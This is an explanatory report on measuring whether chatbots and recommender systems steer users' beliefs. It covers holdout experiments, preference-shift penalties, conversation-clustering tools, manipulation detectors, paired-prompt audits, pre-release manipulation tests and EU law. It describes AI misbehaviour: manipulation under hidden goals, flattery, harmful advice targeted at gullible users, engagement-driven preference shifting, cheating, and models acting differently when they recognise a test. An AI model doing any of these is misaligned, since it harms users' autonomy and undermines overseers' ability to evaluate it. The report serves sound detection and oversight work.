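| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group | Net share who switch sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | 8% |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | 4% |
| 0.05 | about 6,270 | 2% |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 | 0.8% |

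Jakesch and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 for their opinionated writing assistant, and a university team can afford a study large enough to detect an effect of that size. Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

Small effects can matter when a product has many users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. If each of them shifted by 0.02 standard deviations on an evenly split issue, about 1.3 million would switch sides.

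OpenAI could easily test for such a shift, which would take about 78,400 participants. Even if only one person in ten answered the survey, OpenAI would need to invite about 784,000 people, or 0.5% of those users. Outside researchers would have to recruit and pay all 78,400 participants, slightly more than the 76,977 in Hackenburg and colleagues' very large study of political persuasion.

Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants the test needs, because the analyst can then adjust for each person's initial opinion. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number of participants needed to detect the smallest effect in the table falls from 39,200 to about 14,100 per group.

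An experiment that is too small can easily miss a real effect. With 390 people in each group, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 is only about 6%, barely more than the false alarm rate. A company could then truthfully announce that it found no significant influence from its chatbot, even if the effect were real. A company that tests 20 opinions at once, however, should expect about one false alarm, so it should choose its main questions in advance and retest any surprising result.

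### Steering that averages out

A system can change many people's views without changing the average opinion. An agreeable chatbot might lead supporters of a tax to support it more and opponents to oppose it more. These shifts would cancel out, so a simple comparison of averages would show no effect. To detect them, the analyst has to compare people who started on the same side, which is another reason to record opinions beforehand.

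A system can also make its users' opinions more alike. If a chatbot gives everyone the same moderate answer, people on both sides may drift towards it without changing the average opinion. The analyst can look for this by comparing how widely opinions vary in each group. If opinions follow a bell curve, detecting a 5% narrowing takes about 3,100 people per group. Convergence isn't necessarily bad, since people's views also become more alike when they all learn the same fact.

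### Choices, regret and second thoughts

Moving a slider has no real consequences for participants, so a test should also record choices that matter to them. The earlier experiments with e-books and charitable donations did this on a small scale. A holdout test could record what people buy or give over several months. Many studies of manipulation don't measure any effect on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compares 14 earlier datasets and studies on persuasion and manipulation, and lists only three as having checked their results against what real people believed or did.

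Belief surveys are also more useful when researchers repeat them later. Most of the AI's effect had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months. But *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues as evidence that AI advice can have lasting effects on beliefs after people stop receiving it. How long an effect lasts probably depends on the topic and on what people hear afterwards.

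People can hold an opinion for years without regretting it, so regret has to be measured separately. Some weeks after the chatbot conversations, researchers could ask both groups whether they regret any recent purchase, message or decision. People have some regrets whether or not they use a chatbot, so the holdout group would provide a baseline. If 12% of chatbot users and 10% of the holdout group regretted a recent message to a friend or relative, the difference would suggest that the chatbot caused some of the regret. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 people per group.

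The survey can work even if users don't connect their regret with the chatbot. Someone who blames a friend for a falling-out, and not the chatbot's advice, could still report regretting how they handled the argument. But the survey would miss anyone who never found out that the advice was bad, or whose values had changed so much that they were happy with the result.

Regret also doesn't show whether people would accept the influence if they understood it. Researchers could find out more directly by showing people the evidence and asking them. Eslami and colleagues did something similar when they showed Facebook users the posts that the ranking had hidden, and most of the users eventually accepted the filtering.

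A chatbot company could show users their opinions from before and after the experiment, along with the average difference between the groups, and ask whether they were comfortable with it. The company couldn't tell each user how much the chatbot had changed their mind, because an experiment only measures the average effect. Someone whose opinion moved ten points might have moved eight points anyway.

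The influence could also affect the answer, since people whom a chatbot has made fonder of a policy will probably be glad that they now like it. The company should therefore also describe the change to the holdout group and ask whether they would want a chatbot that had this effect. The influence is probably welcome if both groups approve, but approval from only the people it has already changed is much weaker evidence.

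Another method compares the AI's influence with the effect of careful thought. In a deliberative poll, people give their opinions, study balanced material, discuss the issue and then give their opinions again. *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes research by Hewitt and colleagues in which chatbots shifted political opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls had. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests people might have accepted the change after thinking it over. But a chatbot could move people in the same direction for worse reasons, or move them too far.

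### Predicting a shift before release

A holdout test detects steering only after some users have been exposed to it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting the effect before release. The method estimates how a new recommender would change users' preferences, compares that with the change expected under a baseline, and penalises the difference.

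The method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers and describes each item with a list of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user. In an invented example, the first number stands for politics and the second for sport, so a purely political video is (1, 0). If the recommender has shifted a user's preferences to (0.9, 0.1), the video is worth 0.9 to them. If their preferences would have been (0.3, 0.7) under the reference, the video would have been worth 0.3. The method counts the difference of 0.6 as departure from the reference and adds up these differences over time.

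Companies can't observe preferences directly, but they have records of what they showed people and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on such records to infer the preferences behind people's choices and predict how those preferences would develop. They could then simulate the same users with an unreleased recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It also works best with records from several different recommenders, because otherwise the network has little basis for predicting how people would react to a new one.

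The researchers used two references. One was the user's starting preferences. The other was what the user would have come to prefer if the recommender had picked items at random, which they called "natural preference shifts".

They tested the method on simulated users, since nobody knows a real person's true preferences. Users with certain preferences were designed to be more predictable and easier to engage, so a recommender could gain engagement by changing users' preferences. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised engagement over time. A third also planned ahead, but it was rewarded for items that users would have valued under the two references.

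| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term engagement with reference scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that pursued long-term engagement was the most engaging, so a company that looked only at engagement would have chosen it. But it pushed users towards a single region of preferences, and judged by their original preferences, the content it showed them had slightly negative value.

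The third recommender kept users much closer to both references. Its high total is expected, because the researchers had trained it to maximise that total. It also produced about 30% less engagement than the second. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would probably matter to a company that earns its money from engagement.

Those totals use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers used the neural network's estimates instead, the second recommender's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91, while the third's fell from 16.05 to 14.87. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but made the more manipulative recommender look better than it was. The errors could be larger for real people, who are more complicated than these simulated users.

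### Who chooses the reference?

In this method, the designer chooses the reference and how much weight to give it, and neither of the two references is neutral. If a company penalises every departure from starting preferences, its recommender will discourage people from developing new interests. Carroll and colleagues make this objection in their 2023 paper on manipulation, noting that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and often for the better.

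A random recommender avoids that problem, but its feed depends on what the platform has available. If most of the videos are angry political commentary, most of a random feed will be too, and the shift treated as "natural" may be towards anger. In the simulation, the random recommender also moved people's preferences, in the opposite direction from the two engagement recommenders.

Carroll and colleagues chose this baseline as a practical substitute for an ideal they couldn't measure. In that ideal, people could see all the available content and decide for themselves how their preferences should develop. A large departure from the baseline is a reason to investigate, but the researchers don't claim that every departure is harmful.

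A company that wanted to hide its steering could choose its current recommender as the reference, and any steering the recommender already did would then count as normal. Choosing a reference is harder for a chatbot, because random answers would be useless for comparison. The company could use an older version, a plain web search or a chatbot instructed to present both sides, and each might give a different result. Users or an outside body could help choose, and the company should at least publish the reference it used.

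### When the comparison breaks down

Slow influence is hard to detect in a short test. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 0.005 standard deviations a month. After one month, a test would need about 627,000 people per group to detect the shift. If the effect kept building at that rate, it would reach 0.06 after a year, and about 4,400 people per group would be enough. But the company would have to withhold the feature from some users for that year, and people would drop out of the study. If steering drives away the users who dislike it, those who remain will make the chatbot look more welcome than it was.

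The test also has to start before people have used the feature. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that removing a feature may not undo its influence. A company that removed a feature for long-standing users might therefore find no difference and wrongly conclude that the feature had never influenced them.

Another problem is that influence spreads. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can affect what its users write, which other people then read. If members of the holdout group work with chatbot users or read their posts, some of the influence will reach them. If they are influenced a third as much as the users, the test will measure only two thirds of the true effect.

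A company can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals. But people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each extra person adds less information. If opinions within a town have a correlation of 0.01 and each town provides 1,000 participants, the test needs about 11 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.02 then requires about 430 towns in each group.

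Eventually there may be few people left whom AI hasn't influenced. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 72% of the participants already used AI frequently or daily. People who go without one company's chatbot can use a competitor's, so a holdout test may only compare two chatbots. If both push people equally in the same direction, the test won't detect the influence. Companies can still compare versions of their own product, but that won't reveal an influence that all the versions share.

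Even a perfect experiment measures only whether a chatbot influenced people, and some influence is good. If a chatbot's users come to hold more accurate beliefs about vaccines than the holdout group, the company has found steering that it may want to keep. Researchers can check the accuracy of beliefs about vaccines, but not of someone's view of the death penalty. For views like that, they have to rely on whether the person regrets the change, approves of it after reflection, or would have reached the same view through careful deliberation.

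### Who can run these tests, or demand them?

A company can run a holdout test at any time, but may prefer not to know the result. Outsiders usually need the company's cooperation to run one. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies rarely let researchers study their live recommender systems, because the results could damage the companies' reputations. Researchers have worked around this with browser extensions and paid volunteers, but these methods rarely reach tens of thousands of people and can't reproduce a feature that only the company controls.

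EU law gives researchers somewhat more access through the Digital Services Act, which has special rules for very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or mental health. The regulation has been in force since 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). It lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure to content and "the results of A/B tests". A company can't automatically refuse for commercial reasons, though it may be able to impose stricter security conditions.

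The regulation lets a company object that the requested data doesn't exist, so researchers can probably get the results of past tests but can't order new ones. If a company has measured only clicks and approval, it has no belief surveys to hand over. This gives companies a reason not to measure influence.

Researchers may be able to fill part of the gap themselves by surveying users about their beliefs, if a company tells them which users received which version in an A/B test. They would need a legal basis for handling the personal data, and the company might resist. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) raises the related difficulty that the Act never defines "data", which lets platforms interpret the term narrowly as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets.

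These rules will soon apply to a chatbot. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026), the European Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including ordinary conversations in its risk assessments, as part of a system related to search, but the question remains open.

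The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has been binding since February 2025, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide* notes that later amendments to the Act's timetable don't affect it.

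The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. It can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques by exploiting human feedback during training, as the model trained on simulated users did. Regulators can consider scientific evidence and information about a system's real-world effects. A holdout test would be especially relevant because it estimates what people would have decided without the system. But regulators don't have to prove that the system affected a particular percentage of people.

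Most of the steering that only a large experiment could detect would probably be legal. The guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion, and require a significant effect on individuals in each case. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations in political opinion would be unlikely to be illegal, even if it affected a hundred million people. An experiment that compared averages might also miss a chatbot that encouraged a few vulnerable users to harm themselves, which could easily be illegal.

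National authorities enforce the ban and can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has separate powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

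The Digital Services Act may be a better way to get regular testing. Very large services must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, but can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. The Commission could ask a company to include regular holdout tests in such an agreement, with an outside body choosing the questions and publishing the results.

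## Can steering be found by reading conversations or testing the system?

Reading conversations and testing a system can reveal the techniques it uses to influence people, but they are a poor guide to how much people's opinions change. They are still useful because most of these methods cost much less than a holdout test with tens of thousands of participants, some work before anyone has used the product, and none requires users to notice anything.

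### Reading conversations at scale

A company can't have its staff read millions of conversations a day, and many users wouldn't want it to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses language models to do the reading instead:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers.
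3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summaries that still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, which Clio arranges from broad topics down to narrow ones.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It categorised them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

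Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service. Steering could show up in a similar way. If a chatbot recommended a particular laptop in 60% of conversations about laptops, that would be worth investigating, even though each recommendation might look normal on its own.

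An analyst would probably have to go looking for that laptop, though. If Clio groups conversations by what users ask for, slanted advice about laptops ends up in the same group as fair advice. The analyst would need to add a question such as "Which product did the assistant recommend?" Because the laptop might be the best one, the analyst would also need to compare the answers with those from an earlier version of the chatbot.

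The privacy rules can also hide steering aimed at a few people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep, so a tactic used on 40 people could disappear. Anthropic drops the minimum size for safety investigations and lets only a few staff see the results. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. It also can't show what people do after a conversation ends.

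### How reliable are the ratings?

Language models can also rate each conversation for signs of unwanted influence, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of disempowerment. A cheaper model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining ones as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". In a validation test, the cheaper model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of risk. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

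This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. A program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Small error rates also matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. The model rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. If it wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about two thirds of those ratings would be mistakes.

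The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people may never realise they were misled, or may not come back to say so. This part of the analysis therefore has much the same weakness as complaints.

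### Do manipulation detectors find changed minds?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues tested whether software that detects manipulation can measure how much people's beliefs change. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps help. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the question with GPT-4o for at least five turns. One statement was that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

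The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent or selling something. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or none. Each kind came in a personalised version, which used information about the user, and a generic one.

Afterwards, the researchers had GPT-4o apply the instructions from four existing detection frameworks to every conversation. They correlated the results with the size of each person's belief shift, in either direction. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

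| What the detector judged | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|
| Whether the dialogue was manipulative (MentalManip) | −0.022 |
| Whether it contained manipulation of the kind found in courtrooms (CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Whether the chatbot was truthful or deceptive (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Whether it used any unethical persuasion strategy (PersuSafety) | −0.023 |
| How truthful, authentic and fair it was, on average | −0.021 |
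| How persuasive it was overall, from 1 to 5 (PersuSafety) | 0.137 |

Only the overall rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with changes in belief, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The other scores were almost no help in identifying whose beliefs had changed.

The comparison was hard for the detectors because honest advice can also change people's minds, and a manipulation detector shouldn't flag it. MentalManip and CLAIM were also designed for film dialogue and court transcripts, where manipulation may look different from a chatbot's advice about savings. The detectors may still have been good at finding manipulative language, which the study didn't test. But a company can't use the number of flagged conversations to measure influence.

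The researchers then asked four language models to predict the shift directly. Each model saw the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and had to guess the second. The last row shows the result of predicting that nobody's belief would change.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Typical error (points out of 100) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
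| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| Predicting no change | none | just under 16 | n/a |

The models were much better than the detectors at ranking people by how far they had moved. But except for GPT-4o, which did clearly better, their typical errors were about as large as if they had predicted no change for everyone. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

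Some of the correlation may also have come from the first rating, since someone who starts at 5 out of 100 has far more room to move up than down. A company reading ordinary conversations wouldn't have that rating.

The predictions were more accurate when averaged, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A company could probably use the averages to spot a chatbot that moves its users by ten points, but not one that moves them by two, since two of the models' averages were still off by at least two points. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

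### Why a tactic and its effect come apart

A detector looks for tactics in the chatbot's text, but their effect also depends on the reader. Someone who already agrees with the chatbot can't be persuaded much further, and someone who recognises a guilt trip may push back. A calm, factual reply that leaves out the main objection could change many minds without containing anything a detector would flag.

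Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the model a hidden goal and, in one version, also told it to use manipulative tactics. Another language model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal.

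A company that counted tactics would have judged the first version more than three times as manipulative, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about public policy or got them to act. The extra tactics seemed to increase the first version's influence in some of the tests on investments and health.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

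The pattern resembles the result of the farewell experiment, in which the needy plea annoyed many people and was the least effective manipulative reply. If crude tactics are the easiest to detect and the least effective, automated detectors will often miss the same influence that users miss.

### Sending in fake users

Outsiders usually can't read a company's conversations, but they can test its system with a sock-puppet audit. Researchers create accounts, give each one a planned history and record what the system shows it. Liu, Wu and Resnick used this method to test YouTube's "Not interested" button.

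Such accounts can collect enough data to confirm a slant that an ordinary user couldn't, such as the slightly higher share of conservative posts in X's algorithmic feed.

But an audit measures what a feed shows, not how it affects people, and automated accounts may not behave like real users. The "Not interested" button seemed to work much better for the automated accounts than for Mozilla's volunteers, so an auditor who relied on those accounts would probably have overestimated how much the button helps most people.

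Testers can send a chatbot pairs of prompts that differ only in who the user seems to be. For example, they could ask whether to move savings into a risky fund, once as a 35-year-old accountant and once as a recently widowed 80-year-old. Chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt, so testers should send each version many times and check whether the answers differ more between the two users than they do for the same user.

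Paired prompts are especially good at finding steering aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Suppose a similar model gives harmful advice only to users it takes to be gullible, and only half the time. In 1,000 ordinary test conversations, it would give harmful advice about ten times, which a tester might dismiss as occasional mistakes. In 100 pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user seems gullible, it would give harmful advice to about 50 of the gullible users and none of the others.

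However, the tester has to think to test for gullibility. Just 20 yes-or-no traits, such as being over 65 or living alone, can combine in more than a million ways, so a model that reacts to an unusual combination could easily go unnoticed. A new account also has no memory of past conversations, so the test would miss steering that depends on what a chatbot has learned about someone over several months.

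A difference between two answers isn't necessarily bad either. An 80-year-old may need more cautious advice about a risky fund than a 35-year-old does. One way to judge a difference is to show both answers to people like the users in the prompts and ask whether they would object to getting the one given to someone like them.

For longer conversations, a second language model can play the user. Akbulut and colleagues generated some conversations this way and found manipulative tactics more often in them than in conversations with real participants, probably because simulated users behave differently. A company that tested only on simulated users might therefore overestimate how often its model manipulates real ones. A tactic that persuaded a simulated user also might not persuade a person.

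### Testing for manipulation before release

Google DeepMind avoided that problem by testing Gemini 3 Pro on real people. In nine experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured whether participants changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them. For instance, participants could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a cause, an investment or a trial of a health supplement. The causes and products were fictional, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. In the investment experiments, both versions of the model got more people to stake bonus money than one-sided information cards did.

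Results from one country often didn't hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly in only 5 of 14. A company that tested a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effect on Indian users.

The biggest limitation for finding unwanted influence is that the researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. Their results show what the model can do when somebody wants it to steer people, but not whether it steers people in ordinary use. GPT-4o did this when it flattered its users, which nobody at OpenAI intended.

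This fits the purpose of the tests. Google DeepMind (2026) says it wants to track models with capabilities that "could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse.

Anthropic's main published test also concerns misuse. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes an evaluation of how effectively a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less safety training and so is less likely to refuse. This variant performed better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

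Anthropic reports that the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But it notes that the test appears saturated, meaning scores are too high to distinguish between strong models. The test also used simulated targets, so a high score doesn't show that the model could sway real people.

The Opus 5.5 system card has one result closer to everyday steering. The model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts. A chatbot that treats both political sides fairly is less likely to push all its users the same way, though the result doesn't cover what it recommends to shoppers or people in difficult relationships.

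Outsiders can test whether a released model is willing to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models nearly always tried to persuade on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, but did so less often on clearly harmful topics. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. The test counts attempts, so it can't show whether they would have worked.

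### When the model recognises a test

These results are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To check for this, Anthropic has an investigator review each test transcript using tools that analyse the model's internal activity. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

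Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

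This experiment was small and didn't involve manipulation. But if a model's steering fell by the same proportion during a test, the test would detect only about a fifth of the steering that happened in ordinary use. Transcripts of real conversations are less prone to this problem, because the model has less reason to think it's being tested.

### Examining rewards and internal states

An analyst can also look for steering before a model has talked to anyone, by checking whether changing the user would increase any of the rewards used in training. Changing someone's opinions wouldn't increase a reward for correct answers to maths problems, but it might increase a reward for thumbs-up ratings, because people who have come to agree with a chatbot will probably rate it more highly.

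The period over which a system earns its reward can also affect whether it steers users. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender rewarded for long-term engagement served users' original preferences worse than the one rewarded for immediate engagement, because it could earn more reward over time by changing what users wanted.

This kind of analysis takes little work, and it could have alerted OpenAI to the risk of adding user ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. But it shows only that a model has an incentive to steer people, not that it has learned to. An analyst who objected to every such reward would raise many false alarms, since almost any product designed to please its users has some incentive to change them.

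Detecting steering from a model's internal activity is a newer idea with less evidence behind it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites 2025 work by Jaipersaud and colleagues on using linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) to track persuasion through a conversation. Anthropic's work on test awareness suggests that developers can find some relevant states inside a model, but it doesn't measure steering.

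A chatbot with a hidden sales target may represent that target internally, where a probe could find it. But a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings may have no intention to manipulate them, so a probe for that intention could find nothing even if the flattery was changing how users saw themselves.

### What each method offers

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Who can use it | Cost |
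|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping and rating conversations | Tactics and patterns in real use | Rare cases and effects on beliefs | Mostly the company | About $49 per 100,000 conversations with Clio; detailed ratings probably cost more |
| Predicting belief shifts from conversations | Large average shifts | Small shifts and effects on individuals | Anyone with transcripts and people's initial beliefs | Low |
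| Fake accounts and paired prompts | Different treatment of different users | Effects on people, and traits nobody thought to test | Anyone who can open an account | Low for each test, but rises with the number of traits |
| Experiments with paid participants | Changes in beliefs and actions | Slow effects, and steering that appears only in ordinary use | Companies and well-funded researchers | High (Google DeepMind used 10,101 people) |
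| Simulated influence campaigns | Potential for misuse | Effects on real people | Mostly the developer, which has the helpful-only model | Moderate |
| Examining rewards | Reasons a model might learn to steer | Whether it has learned to | Mostly the developer | Low |
| Reading internal states | Possibly hidden aims, and awareness of a test | Steering without an aim | The developer, or anyone if the model's weights are public | Needs specialist staff |

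The cheaper methods can help a company decide what to measure in a holdout test. Suppose paired prompts show that a chatbot gives pensioners more one-sided answers about a new tax. The company could then recruit enough pensioners to measure their opinions separately, whereas a test of all users might miss an effect on this group.
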